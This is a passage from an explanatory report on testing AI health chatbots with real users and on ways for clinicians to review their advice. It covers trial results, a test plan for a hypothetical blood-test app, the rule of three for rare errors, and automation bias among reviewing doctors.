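The drop from 95 to under 35 percent probably exaggerates the gap between the models alone and people using them. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to match. The figures for choosing care may matter more to an operator. The models alone chose the wrong care in 44 percent of cases, so many people would still have been directed to the wrong care even if they and the models had communicated perfectly.

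### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also gave people misleading information. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

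Press reports often describe two people who told GPT-4o about symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and received opposite advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports that they gave the same symptoms, but one called the headache "terrible" and the other the "worst headache ever". In the transcripts, both people mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one whom GPT-4o sent to hospital said that the pain had started suddenly. This difference is more important than the wording because a sudden start is a standard warning sign of this kind of bleeding. A doctor would have asked the other person how the headache began, but GPT-4o told them to lie down in a dark room.

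People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion when a model gave it to them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, yet fewer than 34.5 percent of participants' final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

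By a rough estimate from these figures, about 26 points were lost between the model alone and the model in conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's answer. An operator who only improves the model's knowledge would not reduce the larger loss.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do with the models. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80 percent where participants scored below 20 percent. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. How often they correctly named conditions was unrelated to how often the human participants did.

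### Has the gap narrowed?

The three models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports OpenAI's claim that its current models are significantly better at health questions, which the company bases on internal data about how often they make common mistakes. Rebecca Payne, a GP and co-author of the trial, says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions in triage suggest the same problems remain. Hua and colleagues cite a test that supports her view, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of emergencies. But tests of a model's answers do not show whether people now make better use of them.

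The most encouraging result comes from a Chinese trial that compared LungDiag, a chatbot for respiratory disease, with ordinary web search among 2,400 adults without medical training between April and June 2025. Okaz's *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي*, a Saudi newspaper report on the trial, puts accuracy on diagnosis questions at 81.2 percent with LungDiag and 54.5 percent with search. For triage, the figures were 53.4 and 47.1 percent. People took longer with LungDiag, a median of 527 seconds compared with 461 for search.

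LungDiag runs on GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, with an added layer of specialist knowledge, so a newer generation of model cannot explain the better result. The explanation may be the specialist design, the narrower subject or the weaker comparison, since the control group searched with AI features switched off. Nearly half of the triage answers were still wrong.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google agent between June 2025 and April 2026. One version let users lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed them before giving possible diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top five, and by this measure the interviewing versions were about 28 percent more accurate on average. A fixed list of standard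 medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

That is good evidence for making the AI ask questions, but weaker evidence about overall accuracy, because only 1,228 participants, about 9 percent, reported a diagnosis from a health professional for comparison. The study also scored the AI's list of diagnoses, not what people decided to do. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an earlier Google study, people asked about their own health and considered a version that asked questions more helpful than a standard one, but they had no clear preference about which to use next time.

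Larger trials are on the way. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Syfrah, which tracks clinical trials, participants guess a diagnosis and a level of care, use either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then revise their answers. Comparing the answers before and after shows whether the tool improved them. In Pakistan, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting participants to compare a standard interface with a structured one designed to fix the failures in earlier trials.

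The gap has probably narrowed for naming a condition, at least with tools that specialise or interview the user. The improvement over web search is small for choosing the right care. None of these studies tested a 2026 model with members of the public and scored their decisions, so an operator that launches a service with such a model has to run that test itself.

### A test plan for the blood-test app

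The plan below is a suggestion for the invented blood-test app from the earlier sections, and its numbers are illustrative.

The operator should recruit test participants who resemble the expected users. Staff and clinicians are poor substitutes because they know which facts matter. An online panel is a reasonable start, but it misses people who are uncomfortable with computers, so the operator should also recruit through clinics and community groups. Participants should include people over 65 who take several medicines, people with limited health literacy, people without a regular doctor, and speakers of each language the app supports. Results in English do not carry over to other languages. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that a commercial model continued to under-triage urgent cases in Japanese even after changes that made its answers more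 consistent.

The test should present facts as people would come across them in daily life. The participant receives the laboratory report, a box of ramipril and a photograph of a kitchen shelf with the salt substitute on it. Nobody tells her that the salt substitute matters. If the scenario lists it under "relevant history", the test becomes another exam question, because she no longer has to work out that it is relevant.

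The operator should **compare the app's users with a control group** that uses its normal sources. It should leave AI summaries switched on in that group's search results, so that the test measures whether the app works better than what people would otherwise do today.

Tests should measure the participant's final decision. After using the service, each participant says what they would do next, and the operator compares this with an answer doctors agreed on beforehand, counting under-triage and over-triage separately. The operator can then use the conversation log to find where a wrong decision began. If a key fact never came up, the AI needs to ask more questions. If the AI had the facts but gave bad advice, the fault lies in the model or its instructions. If the AI gave the right advice but the participant chose something else, the app should offer fewer options and one clear next step.

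Scenarios leave out fear, pain and the cost of a taxi to hospital. Once the app passes this stage, a small group can use it for their own results under live supervision, and the operator can ask two weeks later what they did and what a doctor found. Intentions are easier to collect, but people do not always act on them. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 public sessions on the symptom checker Symptomate, with users' reports of the care they meant to seek. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both intentions and the care people received. The study found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of services after an AI assessment, so a well-designed tool may help.

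### Results that should block release

The operator should write down the limits before the test, since a team with a launch date will find reasons to forgive a bad result. Any of these should block release:

- A hard stop fails even once. It is a fixed rule in ordinary software, so a single failure is a defect.
- The AI tells a participant in an emergency scenario to wait or to treat the problem at home.
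- Participants using the app under-triage more often than the control group by more than an agreed margin, either overall or in a planned subgroup.

Some people will ignore correct advice from any source, so one participant who does so should not block release. The last rule therefore compares groups. If app users do only as well as the control group, the operator could still release the app to explain results, but should not claim that it helps people decide where to go.

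A smaller margin requires a larger test. Suppose that 43 percent of the control group choose the right care, as in the Oxford study, and the operator wants to rule out that app users do more than 5 percentage points worse. The test then needs about 1,200 responses per group for the app to have an 80 percent chance of passing if both groups would do equally well. With a margin of 10 points, it needs only about 300. Each subgroup needs similar numbers, so it is better to test a few subgroups with enough responses than a dozen with too few.

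After a failure, the operator should fix the fault and test again with new scenarios, because developers will have adjusted the app to the old ones. The operator should also test again whenever the model changes. The model can change without the operator doing anything if the app uses a model name that the supplier can point to a newer version. Hua and colleagues used one such name, "chat-latest", and note that it does not identify a fixed model.

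### Why 300 clean cases prove little about rare harm

Suppose the app completes 300 test cases without a serious error. An app with a true serious error rate of 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing this, because each case would have a 99 percent chance of going well and 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05.

If *n* independent cases produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

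| Cases with no serious error | Highest compatible rate | Serious errors a day at that rate, with 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 2 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the test cannot show that. In a clinic study of Google's AMIE chatbot, supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety in 98 analysed cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. That result is still consistent with supervisors needing to stop up to 3 percent of conversations. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, so an operator who sees one serious error in 300 cases can rule out only rates above about 1.6 percent.

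The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble live use. Running ten scenarios 30 times each does not give 300 independent cases. If only 30 of the 300 participants are over 65, a test that finds no errors is still compatible with a 10 percent error rate in that group.

An operator can learn more about missed emergencies from 300 test cases if all of them are emergencies. If 2 percent of live cases are emergencies, a random sample of 300 contains about six, and an app that handles all six correctly could still miss nearly 40 percent of emergencies. If all 300 test cases are different emergencies and the app misses none, it probably misses no more than 1 percent of emergencies. Since emergencies make up 2 percent of use, that is at most one missed emergency in 5,000 answers, the same limit that 15,000 random cases with no misses would give. This holds only if the emergencies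 written for the test are as hard to recognise as real ones, which the operator can check only by having clinicians read live cases after launch.

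## Choosing where clinicians review the AI's work

An operator whose AI service advises individual users has to decide when a clinician reviews each case. Early review can stop an error before it reaches anyone, but it makes users wait or occupies a clinician for a whole conversation. Later review doesn't delay users, but some errors will already have caused harm.

### Five arrangements compared

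| Arrangement | Errors a clinician can stop | Delay for the user | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Any that show in the conversation, as they happen | A wait for a free supervisor, then none | The whole conversation |
| Review before release | Any that show in the draft, before the user reads it | Minutes to days, depending on the queue | One review per case |
| Review after release | Those the clinician can still undo | None | One review per case, at a time the operator chooses |
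| Sampled review | Mainly faults that would recur in later cases | None | One review per sampled case |
| Clinician on request | Those in cases that the user or the AI hands over | None for most users, a wait for those who ask | One consultation per request |

Suppose the woman with a potassium level of 5.8 on a Friday evening has failing kidneys, and the AI wrongly concludes that her repeat test can wait until Monday.

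Under live supervision, a clinician would see that the AI never asked the user about her kidneys or salt substitute, and could step in. But the service needs an available clinician for every chat, so the user might have to book a slot.

With review before release, she sees no advice about timing until a doctor has approved the draft. If a doctor is on duty, they can change "Monday" to "tonight", but if the draft waits in a queue until Saturday morning, the delay may harm her as much as the error would have. The service therefore still needs a hard stop for dangerous values.

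If clinicians review the AI's advice only after its release, the patient immediately sees the mistaken advice to wait until Monday. A doctor who checks the case an hour later can phone her and send her to hospital, but one who checks it on Monday morning can only record the error. The deadline for review therefore has to be shorter than the time an error takes to cause harm.

Some services set very short deadlines for review. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The same doctor then reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. Alan does not let Mo handle high-risk conversations. The staff of Therabot, a mental health chatbot,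 monitor all its responses and contact the patient after an inappropriate one. Both services need clinicians on duty whenever users are chatting, which limits how far they can grow.

Sampled review has a precedent in the supervision of nurse practitioners, nurses whose advanced training lets them diagnose and treat. In some US states they practise under a written agreement with a doctor, which may include audits of their charts or prescriptions. The comparison is generous to the AI, because a nurse practitioner has a licence and years of training. Sampling would probably not help the woman with high potassium, because a 10 percent sample leaves a 90 percent chance that nobody reads her case. But the operator may learn from the sample that the AI often fails to ask about salt, and can then correct the fault for later users.

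Clinicians who review cases only on request can help only when a case is flagged for them. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes a question to nurse-midwives when it cannot answer, and they vote on a reply. This works well for questions that the chatbot flags as too hard, but the nurse-midwives would never see a question that it answered confidently but wrongly.

### How g-AMIE prepares a case for a doctor

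In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues presented g-AMIE, a research version of Google's AMIE chatbot (the "g" stands for guardrails). The AI interviews the patient but withholds individualised medical advice until a doctor has approved it. The doctor does not have to be present for the interview and can review the advice hours later.

Three agents share the work. An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and its own part of the task. A case passes through five steps:

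1. The first agent interviews the patient about symptoms, past illnesses, family history and medicines. After each answer it updates a summary and uses it to choose the next question. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart. It then gives the patient a summary to correct, invites questions and explains that a doctor will see the transcript.
2. A second agent checks every message before the patient sees it. If it finds individualised advice, it rewrites the message, with at most three attempts per turn. The designers did not rely on the first agent's instructions alone, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one.
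3. A third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). It summarises the facts first, draws conclusions from them, and then drafts a message to the patient.
4. The doctor opens the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the draft but cannot alter the transcript.
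5. The doctor sends the draft as it stands, edits and sends it, or sends a standard message that asks the patient to come back for a follow-up consultation.

The team designed the screen after hour-long interviews with 10 outpatient doctors, who asked to see the original conversation. Their request was sensible, because the note can be wrong even when the interview was good. In one test case, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The note would have looked coherent to a doctor who read nothing else. A doctor can find this kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript, but the comparison won't reveal a question the AI never asked.

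K Health, a commercial virtual clinic, starts similarly. Its chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Licensed clinicians read the transcript and then deal with the patient directly, so they can ask any missing questions immediately. A doctor using g-AMIE's cockpit has to order another consultation to do so.

### The simulated study

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE by text chat with actors playing patients from 60 written scenarios. Half of the scenarios involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician associates to handle independently, and the rest involved conditions beyond that scope.

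Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career doctors, and once with a clinician from a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. The human clinicians followed the same rules as the AI. They interviewed the patient, withheld advice, and wrote a SOAP note and a draft message. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview. A further 19 doctors judged the results.

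| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that withheld individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Scenarios in which edits failed to improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |

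An AI grader scored the first-choice diagnoses, and the doctors who judged the lists of possible diagnoses also rated g-AMIE's higher. g-AMIE covered 64.2 percent of the red-flag symptoms, the signs of serious illness that the scenario writers wanted somebody to ask about, compared with 40.0 and 51.7 percent for the two control groups. Each scenario listed ten such symptoms, and the researchers point out that a good clinician would not ask about all of them, so missing some does not necessarily make an interview unsafe. Still, the reviewing doctors often made decisions without answers that an examiner had considered important.

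The 90 percent figure for withheld advice also needs some care, because people disagree about what counts as advice. A single evaluator judged each conversation and found none in which g-AMIE had definitely given advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, their agreement was 80 percent. In one borderline case, an actor gave a blood pressure reading and g-AMIE replied that a more detailed log would help, "but for now, that's fine". The AI probably meant the log, but a patient could easily think it meant her blood pressure.

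A rate of one conversation in ten is high for an operator. Patients read advice given during the interview before any doctor sees the case, so doctors review that advice only after its release, even though the service did not choose this arrangement. The review screen should therefore highlight messages that may contain advice so that the doctor can correct them in the reply.

The 93.3 percent acceptance figure includes drafts that the doctors changed before sending, so it does not measure agreement either. Only 55 percent of the AI's scenarios gave them no clinically significant reason to edit the message. A company that reported the acceptance figure as 93 percent concordance would be counting many corrections as agreement. It should separately count drafts sent unchanged, drafts sent after a clinical correction, and rejected drafts.

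### What the doctors' edits achieved

The doctors' edits failed to improve diagnostic quality in 93.3 percent of AI scenarios, including 21.7 percent in which they reduced it. Out of 60 scenarios, that means quality improved in 4, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 43. The match with the earlier 93.3 percent is a coincidence.

The 43 are less alarming than they sound, because when the AI's diagnosis was already right, the best a doctor could do was leave it alone, which the study counts as a failure to improve. A good draft also has more room to get worse than to get better. The same doctors improved 20 percent of the cases from early-career doctors and about 17 percent of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose diagnoses were weaker to begin with. Vedadi and colleagues mention regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed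 by more ordinary ones, as a possible explanation.

The 13 that got worse are harder to dismiss, and diagnosis was not the only problem. The evaluators also judged each doctor's final decision on the case. They considered it appropriate in 50 percent of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3 percent, they found that the doctor had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7 percent they had too little information to judge.

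The doctors consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up recommendations but worsen the test recommendations. An operator could therefore ask reviewers to concentrate on facts and follow-up, and to give a reason when they change a test or a diagnosis. This approach would need its own trial, because requiring reasons could also discourage necessary edits.

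The researchers give several reasons why the review may have worked badly. They had not trained the doctors for it. The doctors did not know which tests and clinics the imaginary patient could use, and in interviews they complained that the screen gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. The doctors and the evaluators may also have had different ideas of what a good note is for, since some doctors were editing for the patient and others for the next clinician or the insurer.

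Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with human clinicians. Doctors normally discuss diagnoses as they talk with patients, and few have practised interviewing by text while withholding their opinion. The workflow suited the AI, so the scores do not show how it would compare with doctors or nurses in ordinary practice. Sixty scenarios with known answers do not represent a clinic's patients, and actors are not an exact substitute for people who are ill. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

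The authors expect their results to be a lower bound, since trained reviewers who know the system should do better. This is plausible for the editing, but the interviews may be harder with real patients. Actors have a script with the relevant facts, while many participants in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms. The study also compared quality before and after editing, which is different from measuring how often reviewers catch errors. Automation bias could make reviewers approve a dangerous draft even if they handle ordinary ones well.

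### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version of AMIE with real patients under live supervision. The preprint came out in March 2026, and *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), a post on Google's blog, announced the journal version in October. Because this version named possible diagnoses to patients as they chatted, which g-AMIE is not allowed to do, any protection had to be in place during the chat.

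The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients had booked urgent appointments, and clinic staff had already decided they did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment and shared their screen on a video call, while an internal medicine specialist watched with camera and microphone off.

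The supervisor had to stop the chat if there was a risk that the patient would harm themselves or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if there was a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. After the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. A different doctor then saw the patient, and was meant to read AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand.

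Of the 114 patients who began, 100 finished the conversation and 98 of them also attended their appointment. The supervisors stopped no conversations, but they did step in, and published counts of how often differ. The preprint reports three remarks to patients, one asking about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explaining when to seek emergency care, and one correcting AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. For the *Lancet* version, TechTarget reports one hallucination (a made-up statement) and clarifications in five cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six chats. If the later count is right, supervisors had something to add or correct in up to about 6 percent of conversations.

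"No safety stops" is therefore a narrower result than "no errors". The study also lacked the riskiest patients. None of its patients went to emergency care, so, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, the researchers could not observe how AMIE handles a real emergency. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved, and the study had no comparison group. The team switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations because of computing delays, so the result covers two models with about 50 conversations each. Alphabet funded this study too.

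Two patients had to leave the study mid-chat because they wanted help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. Patients will still raise topics that a service excludes at sign-up, so the service needs a person or an automated check to catch them.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, but its first choice was right in only 56 percent. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but also a frightening wrong one. TechTarget reports that one clinician noticed that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE mentioned lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A doctor at a later appointment can tell the patient that lymphoma is unlikely, but only after the patient has worried for days. A doctor who reviewed AMIE's output before the patient saw it could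 have removed the mention of lymphoma.

Having doctors read the transcript before the appointment proved less reliable than live supervision. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the treating doctors said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. In 33 of the 44 cases where they did read it, they found it helpful. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some doctors also disliked receiving it outside their preparation time because they then had to go over the same patient twice. An operator should therefore record whether a clinician opened and completed each review, since sending them a case is little evidence that they reviewed it.

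Live supervision took a lot of doctors' time. One doctor stayed for the whole conversation, helped some patients with logins and screen sharing, and held the talk afterwards. A second doctor then saw the patient as usual. Brodeur and colleagues call the method resource-intensive but suggest it as a gold standard for safety oversight. It suits a trial or the first weeks after launch, when an operator knows least about its service and has few users.

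### How many cases one doctor can review

Review before release also takes considerable time. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60 percent of the time a doctor needs for a whole consultation by text. At that rate, a doctor can review about 1.7 times as many cases as they could handle through text consultations. For example, if a consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12, a doctor can complete 24 consultations or 40 reviews in an eight-hour shift.

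This estimate leaves out the cases that still need a full consultation after review. If *r* is the review time as a share of a consultation and *f* is the share of cases that need a full consultation afterwards, one doctor can handle 1 ÷ (*r* + *f*) times as many cases as before. The doctors in the simulated study rejected 6.7 percent of g-AMIE's drafts. If each rejected draft leads to a full consultation, *f* is 0.067, and with *r* at 0.6 the gain falls from 1.7 to 1.5 times, or 36 cases a shift. If one case in ten needs a consultation, the gain stays below tenfold however fast the review is.

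The 60 percent is uncertain. The consultation times come from an earlier experiment with different doctors, in which the doctors and AMIE interviewed simulated patients by text. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), which reports that experiment, cautions that text chat was unfamiliar to the doctors and did not represent usual practice. If unfamiliarity slowed them down, review looks more efficient than it is. A doctor who could settle the same case in a 12-minute phone call would save no time by reviewing a draft for 12 minutes.

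Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports on a test of six language models that drafted replies to real, anonymised patient messages. The models made errors, suggested too many diagnoses and did not ask key follow-up questions. The report adds that earlier studies found AI can slow doctors down because they spend more time filling gaps and editing. One of the researchers, a family doctor who gets roughly 500 messages a week, wanted to know whether AI could lighten that load, and the answer was that it might, with qualifications.

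Software that wrote shorter notes could raise the gain. g-AMIE's notes were longer than the human clinicians' notes and took slightly longer to review, and many edits only shortened them. If shorter notes cut review time to 30 percent of the length of a consultation, and the share of follow-ups stayed the same, one doctor could handle about 2.7 times as many cases. But the doctors described reviewing and editing as hard work, so a day of 40 reviews may be more tiring than a day of 24 consultations.

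### Why services move towards later or sampled review

Even a 2.7-fold gain is small compared with the growth of a popular app, because the number of reviewing doctors still has to rise with the number of users. The next table gives an illustrative estimate of the clinician time needed for 1,000 cases a day. It assumes that an AI conversation or a doctor's consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12 minutes, the sample is 10 percent, and 5 percent of users ask for a clinician. It leaves out follow-up consultations and the supervisor's talk with the patient.

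| Arrangement | Clinician hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | 333 | About 42 |
| Review before release | 200 | 25 |
| Review after release | 200 | 25 |
| Sampled review | 20 | 2.5 |
| Clinician on request | 17 | About 2 |

Review after release takes as many hours as review before release, since a clinician still reads every case, but the operator has more freedom to choose when the work happens. Suppose 100 users finish their conversations at about seven in the evening, and four doctors on duty can each review five cases an hour. Under review before release, the last user gets an answer at midnight. To answer everyone by eight o'clock, the operator would need 20 doctors, most of whom would have little to do for the rest of the night. If the AI's answers go out immediately, four doctors are enough and no user has to wait.

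The argument for this is medical as well as commercial. Delay can harm people, such as a user who waits three hours for a reply about chest pain or a child's fever. But the errors in those 100 answers remain uncorrected until a doctor reviews them, and the last user may have acted on her answer by midnight.

Sampled review offers the largest saving, which makes it attractive to any company that pays doctors by the hour. But it protects users less, and a low error rate can hide this. Suppose the service makes five serious errors in its 1,000 daily cases. A random 10 percent sample contains one of them every two days on average, by which time about ten have reached users. If reviewers notice only half of the errors they see, the operator finds its first after about four days and 20 errors. Sampling is still useful because an AI tends to repeat its mistakes, so one discovery can lead to a correction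 for everybody. However, it monitors the service as a whole and leaves most individual users unprotected.

### Assigning reviews in the blood-test app

An operator can decide when clinicians should review each function's output by asking how late a clinician could still undo the worst plausible error. If the clinician must correct the error before the user acts on it, the review has to come before release. If the error can stand for a day without harm, review after release is enough, provided a clinician does it within that day.

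In the hypothetical blood-test app, clinicians should review advice on when to repeat a potassium test before the app releases it, because the user may act on it the same evening. Hard-stop cases and questions about tonight's tablet should bypass this review, since writing and approving a draft could take longer than the user can wait.

The operator can prevent review from delaying the ramipril renewal by having the app ask about it a week before the tablets run out. The prescriber can then take a day to review it while the patient still has tablets. Many arguments for releasing first and reviewing later are based on last-minute requests, and starting those requests earlier is better than weakening review.

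The AI may give plain explanations of results on its own, and clinicians can review a sample of them. The sample should include extra conversations in which the user went on to ask what to do, because an explanation is most likely to have turned into advice there.

Each function with a required review also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the limit passes. Releasing the draft automatically is dangerous because the service would send out the most unreviewed drafts on its busiest nights, when the queue is longest. A safer app sends the overdue case to an on-call clinician. If none is free, it tells the user that no one has reviewed her case yet and where she can get care now.

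## Checking that reviewers catch errors

When a clinician approves a draft, the service logs the clinician's name and the time. The log looks the same whether the clinician compared the draft with the transcript or only glanced at it. An operator that relies on clinicians to stop the AI's errors therefore has to measure the share they stop, called the catch rate.

### Why careful doctors approve wrong drafts

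Psychologists divide errors caused by automation bias into commission errors, such as agreeing with the draft that the woman with a potassium level of 5.8 can wait until Monday, and omission errors, such as not considering salt because the draft doesn't mention it.

A reviewer who sees a run of correct outputs has good reason to check the next one less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3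 and 45.5 percent. Every participant saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the drop in accuracy. In a live service where 2 percent of drafts are wrong, a reviewer would see 49 correct drafts for every wrong one.

A draft also sets the reviewer's first impression, an effect called anchoring. Researchers measure it by the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*), where *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates that 40 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates alone and, two weeks later, with AI. The AI's figure influenced the final estimates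 almost as much as the experts' own earlier figures did. Giving weight to good advice is sensible, and these experts had already formed their own view, which a doctor who opens a finished draft may never do.

Checking an AI's output takes more effort than approving it, which usually takes one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A doctor who can approve a draft in a second but has to write three sentences to reject it faces the same pressure.

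### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The trial closest to a reviewing doctor's situation took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes a case. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and critically evaluating their output. The researchers randomly gave half of the doctors ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors could ignore ChatGPT and use their normal resources, but about 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

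Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 percent in the group with correct advice and 73.3 percent in the group with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice, which dilute the effect. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points.

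Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that training did not remove the bias, but it can't show whether training reduced it. The results also may not apply to an operator's reviewers. The doctors were making diagnoses with optional AI help, while a reviewer's whole job is to check the AI, which might make her more suspicious of it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors, nearly all of them qualified specialists, each answer 16 dermatology questions alone. The doctors then saw answers from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical sources. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answers and could then revise their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

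That is a good result for the average patient, but it is weak evidence of how well doctors catch errors. CORA was wrong in 48 decisions where the doctor had started with the right answer, and the doctors kept their answer in 31 of them, or 64.6 percent. The published counts imply that CORA and the doctor's first answer were both wrong in another 44 decisions, and the doctors corrected none of these. By this rough calculation, CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. The doctors had been right in 48 of these when working alone and ended up right in 31, a catch rate of about 34 percent.

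When doctors thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that no citation supported it. The numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by the answer may have read its citations more generously. Even so, an operator should not assume that links to sources will protect its reviewers from being misled. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a related experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when they came with visual explanations.

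People can be too trusting of advice from other people as well as from machines. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that humans had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered the doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried. A reviewer may therefore defer to a colleague's approval as readily as to the AI's draft.

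### Doctors who edit drafted replies

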